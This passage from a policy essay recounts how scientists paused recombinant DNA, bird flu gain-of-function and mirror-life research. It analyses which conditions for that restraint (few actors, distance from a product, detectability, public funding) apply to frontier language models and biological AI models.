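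Scientists and former officials can keep talking in the meantime. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019, and MacCarthy and Schonander credit such meetings with preparing the ground for official ones. This year the work produced a Brookings report on the risks of non-state actors using AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of more than 50 experts, reports that several thought informal exchanges could still improve safety when governments move slowly. Informal talks can't oblige a Chinese DNA maker to check its orders, but they could settle what a good check involves before the two governments are ready to require one.

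## When scientists held back: recombinant DNA, bird flu and mirror life

Biologists have agreed several times to stop work they thought might be dangerous, even while competing with each other for discoveries. They suspended some genetic engineering in 1974 and some bird flu research in 2012. Since 2024, the scientists who hoped to build mirror-image bacteria appear to have dropped the idea.

Scientists therefore sometimes hold back despite competition, though one person can still ignore a consensus. An international summit declared in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to make gene-edited babies before anyone had shown the method was safe. Three years later, He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited.

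### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, led some of the earliest work, but postponed one experiment after colleagues warned that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces much of the fear and excitement about the technique to experiments that two of Berg's graduate students planned, carried out or abandoned.

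In April 1974 Berg brought seven scientists together at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In an open letter published in Science that July, the group asked researchers everywhere to suspend the experiments it considered most dangerous. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

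The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 more than 130 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, but not to do the most dangerous ones. NIH made these principles conditions of its grants in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later, when the feared accidents had not happened.

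Because everyone stopped together, the moratorium did little to hurt any researcher's chance of being first. In the hypothetical race from the discussion of Evo 2, a laboratory that pauses has a 5% risk each month of losing to its rival. If it pauses alone for seven months, its chance of losing is 1 − 0.95^7 ≈ 30%. If the rival pauses too, the risk during those months is zero.

Berg may have lost more by his earlier decision to hold back alone. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, showed how to clone genes in bacteria, which Berg's laboratory had put off trying. Stanford applied for a patent on their method in November 1974, during the moratorium, which didn't cover most uses of the method. Licences eventually earned about $255 million. Berg's career survived, and he shared the 1980 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But speaking out had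 set off a public outcry and threats of regulation, and according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), he didn't want to answer when asked whether he regretted it.

Caution became harder to maintain once a product was at stake. By 1977 several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene. A team in San Francisco used biological material that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved version. A Harvard team had to take its experiments on the human gene to a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, worked with synthetic DNA, which the strictest rules did not cover, and won the race in 1978.

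Critics have long complained that the scientists regulated themselves to stop others from regulating them. The organisers of Asilomar limited the discussion to safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists were making public policy in private. An article carried by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that Asilomar's legacy is less any specific rule than this model of self-government, which can win the public's acquiescence. The critics have a point, because scientists lobbied against federal bills in 1977, and none passed. But the wish to avoid legislation also gave scientists a reason to keep the moratorium, since a violation would have strengthened the case for a law.

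### The bird flu papers and the voluntary pause

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. That year, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Both groups had NIH funding, and they argued that the results would help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature. Critics feared a laboratory accident, or that someone would use the papers as instructions.

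Fouchier had sent his paper to Science and Kawaoka his to Nature. In December 2011 a board that advises the US government on biosecurity asked both journals to leave out key details. A World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication, partly because nobody had a workable way to give the missing details only to those who needed them. The US board then reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's.

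The Dutch government also made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could publish. Fouchier had announced his result first, but Kawaoka's paper came out in May 2012 and Fouchier's in June. Both scientists got full credit in leading journals after a delay of some months. Managed access to the details might have satisfied both sides, but there was not yet a system like the one IBBIS now runs for Microsoft's study of DNA screening.

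In January 2012, while the dispute continued, 39 flu researchers promised to stop such experiments for 60 days. They included Fouchier, Kawaoka and Hualan Chen, who led a group at China's Harbin Veterinary Research Institute. The researchers extended the pause, then ended it after about a year in countries that had settled their safety rules. No signatory seems to have broken it.

The signatories said they wanted time to explain the benefits of their research, so the pause was partly an attempt to protect the field's reputation. The two leading groups also gave up little by pausing, because they had already finished the experiments that made them famous and neither could overtake the other while both were waiting.

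### When the government stopped paying

The US government imposed the next halt. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped funding gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and officials worried about changes that would help these viruses spread or cause disease. The halt initially covered 21 projects, but NIH later exempted about half.

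The US government lifted the funding pause in December 2017, when it introduced a framework for reviewing such projects, but it didn't approve the resumption of Fouchier's and Kawaoka's work until 2019. Their funding halt therefore lasted over four years, compared with one year for their voluntary pause. It also applied to Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands, because NIH funded the work there.

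A funder's control over risky research depends on how it defines the work it restricts. NIH decided that coronavirus research it was partly funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell outside the 2014 pause. After Covid-19, American politicians and scientists argued bitterly over whether that decision was right. Reason (2025) notes that fears of a pandemic caused by gain-of-function research were once mainstream, but arguments over the origins of Covid-19 have polarised the subject.

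In May 2025, President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. The same order required officials to revise the DNA-screening rules. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) promotes the order under a heading about "American biotechnology dominance". The administration believed it was in a race with China, yet it halted a category of its own research. The race may have made this easier, since the order also cut off funding for such work in China.

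Officials had 120 days to write the policy but took almost 15 months. The White House released it on 28 July 2026, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that is likely to make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if serious harm to society could result. Scientists may do research with a smaller chance of such an outcome only after an independent body has reviewed it, which should normally take no more than 90 days. Those who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

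The policy doesn't stop anyone from using private money. A ban would require a new law. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures, and warns that not doing so may affect their chances of getting federal money later.

Agencies had until mid-October 2026 to set up the review body and until mid-November to give institutions guidance. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the review system are ready, so suspended projects will probably remain on hold into 2027. This protects the public if officials are slow, but it leaves scientists waiting indefinitely even when their work turns out to be harmless. One critic quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) argues that existing safeguards already support safe science and asks what specific gap another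 committee would fill.

### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. None exists, and evolution could not produce one from ordinary life.

Until recently, building mirror life was a respectable ambition. Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* describes a February 2019 workshop where some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists discussed what the US National Science Foundation should fund and chose mirror bacteria as a leading candidate. The European Union, the United States and China all funded mirror-life projects, according to BBC Science Focus. In the same year as the workshop, however, the foundation Open Philanthropy began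 funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biosecurity, including the dangers of mirror life.

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade immune systems, which identify microbes largely by the shape of their molecules (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. The bacteria could then spread through ecosystems and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists had made creating mirror bacteria a long-term goal, and most had at first been sceptical of the danger.

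Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They recommended no new limits on research into individual mirror molecules, which could serve as long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

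The appeal seems to have worked so far. Scientists who had won a $3 million American grant for mirror cells in 2019 were among those who changed their minds, according to McCarty and Moorhouse in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. A team working on the issue said in Think Global Health that, to the best of its knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped. That statement can't rule out secret work, but *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) puts the cost of a determined effort to speed up the creation of mirror bacteria at $500 million to $1 billion. That is at least 160 times the 2019 grant, and spending on that scale would be hard to hide in such a small field.

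Scientists gave up a distant ambition and some grant money, but they could keep working on mirror drugs and synthetic cells. Holding back therefore required a much smaller sacrifice than withdrawing a product would have.

Official support has grown slowly. Germany's biological safety committee backed the main findings in 2025. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that a statement from a conference marking Asilomar's 50th anniversary opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. It also reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Britain's main public research funder added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The American policy of July 2026 goes further by classing the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research and banning federal funding for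 it.

### Chinese researchers and other dissenters

Scientists at Tianjin University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences helped write the warning, so it was not an American attempt to hold China back. The best-known objection also comes from China, from Ting Zhu of Westlake University in Hangzhou, who leads one of the most advanced groups working on mirror molecules. In Nature, Zhu (2025) agrees that prohibiting dangerous organisms should be uncontroversial, but opposes early moratoria on the basic research that might one day lead to them.

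Zhu argues that mirror life is too distant to justify limits now. His group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. It has been trying since 2016 to build a simplified mirror ribosome, the machinery that makes proteins, and is still years from success. A working mirror ribosome could speed up drug discovery considerably. A mirror bacterium would need hundreds to thousands of different components, and nobody can yet assemble even an ordinary living cell from its parts.

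Zhu proposes treating the first such ordinary cell as a checkpoint. A mirror version would be much harder to make, so he thinks there would still be time to write rules after that. He has a stake in the outcome, since a strict rule on ribosomes could end his main project, but his technical points are strong.

The RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) rejects this kind of wait-and-see approach, arguing that there are few reliable warning signs and that it might already be too late to contain mirror life once the first experiment succeeds. It also warns against treating mirror life as a contest. It calls for the United States to work with China first, and to promise never to develop mirror life even if it suspects someone else is doing so. A country gains nothing by winning a race to make an organism that would threaten its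 own crops and people.

The two positions are closer than they look. Laws and treaties take years, so governments could start work now on banning mirror organisms and postpone most limits on useful precursors until Zhu's checkpoint. *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, by Evans, Callender and colleagues, similarly proposes points at which researchers should stop and think. Two members of that group had signed the Science warning. A reply in Issues in Science and Technology, *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, objects that rules designed for legitimate researchers need a wider margin if someone might build mirror organisms to cause harm.

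Other dissenters doubt the danger itself. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and wouldn't survive well (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). Stephen Turner's blog post *Mirror Life* (2025) says the warning follows a series of scares, beginning with recombinant DNA, over research that brought benefits without the predicted disasters.

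That record is a good reason to distrust predictions of disaster, but recombinant DNA offered benefits that mirror bacteria don't. Their most plausible use is to manufacture mirror molecules, which chemists can already make in other ways. Ellington may well be right about how the bacteria would fare, but if he is wrong, the damage could be irreversible. We lose little by not testing his prediction.

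### What AI changes about mirror life

The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reported in October 2026 that progress in AI and synthetic biology was bringing mirror life closer. Cuéllar and colleagues also mention that AI could shorten the wait of ten years or more. Neither gives a figure for the time AI would save.

The main obstacle is probably making the components and assembling them into a living cell, rather than designing proteins. A mirror protein is the reflection of an ordinary one, so nature already supplies many of the designs. The AI-designed phages are a poor guide to the difficulty of building a cell, because their 11-gene genomes relied on ordinary bacteria for everything else. AI may matter more indirectly, by speeding up research on ordinary synthetic cells, which could then serve as a template for mirror cells. If it does, Zhu's checkpoint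 could arrive earlier and leave less time afterwards than he expects.

### The conditions that made restraint hold

Four conditions help to explain why scientists kept these promises. AI developers meet only some of them.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Bird flu, 2012 | Mirror life | Frontier language models | Biological AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups able to do the work | Few, but rising quickly | At most a few dozen | None yet | A handful, with open models some months behind | Hundreds |
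| Nearest product | Years away | None of much value | At least a decade away | Already on sale | Already in use |
| Would others notice a violation? | Usually, on publication | Usually, on publication | Probably, given the cost | At release, but often not in training | At release, but often not in training |
| Main source of money | Governments | Governments | Governments and foundations | Investors and customers | Governments, foundations and companies |

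A small number of groups makes agreement easier, but doesn't ensure that everyone will keep to it. If each of the 39 bird flu signatories had a 5% chance of breaking the promise, independently of the others, the chance of all of them keeping it would have been 0.95^39, or about 14%. But their decisions were not independent. They had signed a public letter, knew one another and depended on many of the same funders and journals, so anyone who broke the promise would have had a lot to lose. The few companies that build frontier language models could make a similar promise, but this would be harder for the developers of biological models, who are far more numerous and scattered, and many of whom have never met.

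Distance from a product probably matters most to whether scientists hold back. The recombinant DNA moratorium ended about eight years before human insulin made by bacteria went on sale, and rule-breaking became tempting when companies and universities began racing to make it. AI companies already have customers and investors to satisfy. A drug company might face the same temptation with mirror life. John Glass, a scientist who signed the warning, said in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* that he could imagine a drug company promising to build a completely safe version and asking everyone to trust it.

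Violations are easier to spot in a laboratory science where people get credit by publishing how they did the work than in AI development. Outsiders can test a released AI model, but they can't easily tell what data it was trained on or see an unreleased one. Some violations may be hard to detect in biology too. Participants at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) were still asking which methods could detect mirror material.

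Public funders have little influence over the companies behind frontier language models, which raise billions from investors. They have much more influence over university groups, which build most of the publicly documented biological models. A funder could make safety tests or data exclusion a condition of a grant, as NIH did with the Asilomar precautions. Researchers might then look for another funder, a weakness that Cuéllar and colleagues also see in funding bans on mirror life. But training the largest biological models costs millions of dollars, and few organisations would pay for it.

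The American government has mostly chosen not to use this power. Its 2026 policy covers federally funded scientists who plan to make a dangerous agent designed by a computer, but exempts purely computational research, including model development, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy calls for monitoring work at the boundary of AI and biology but not for banning it outright.
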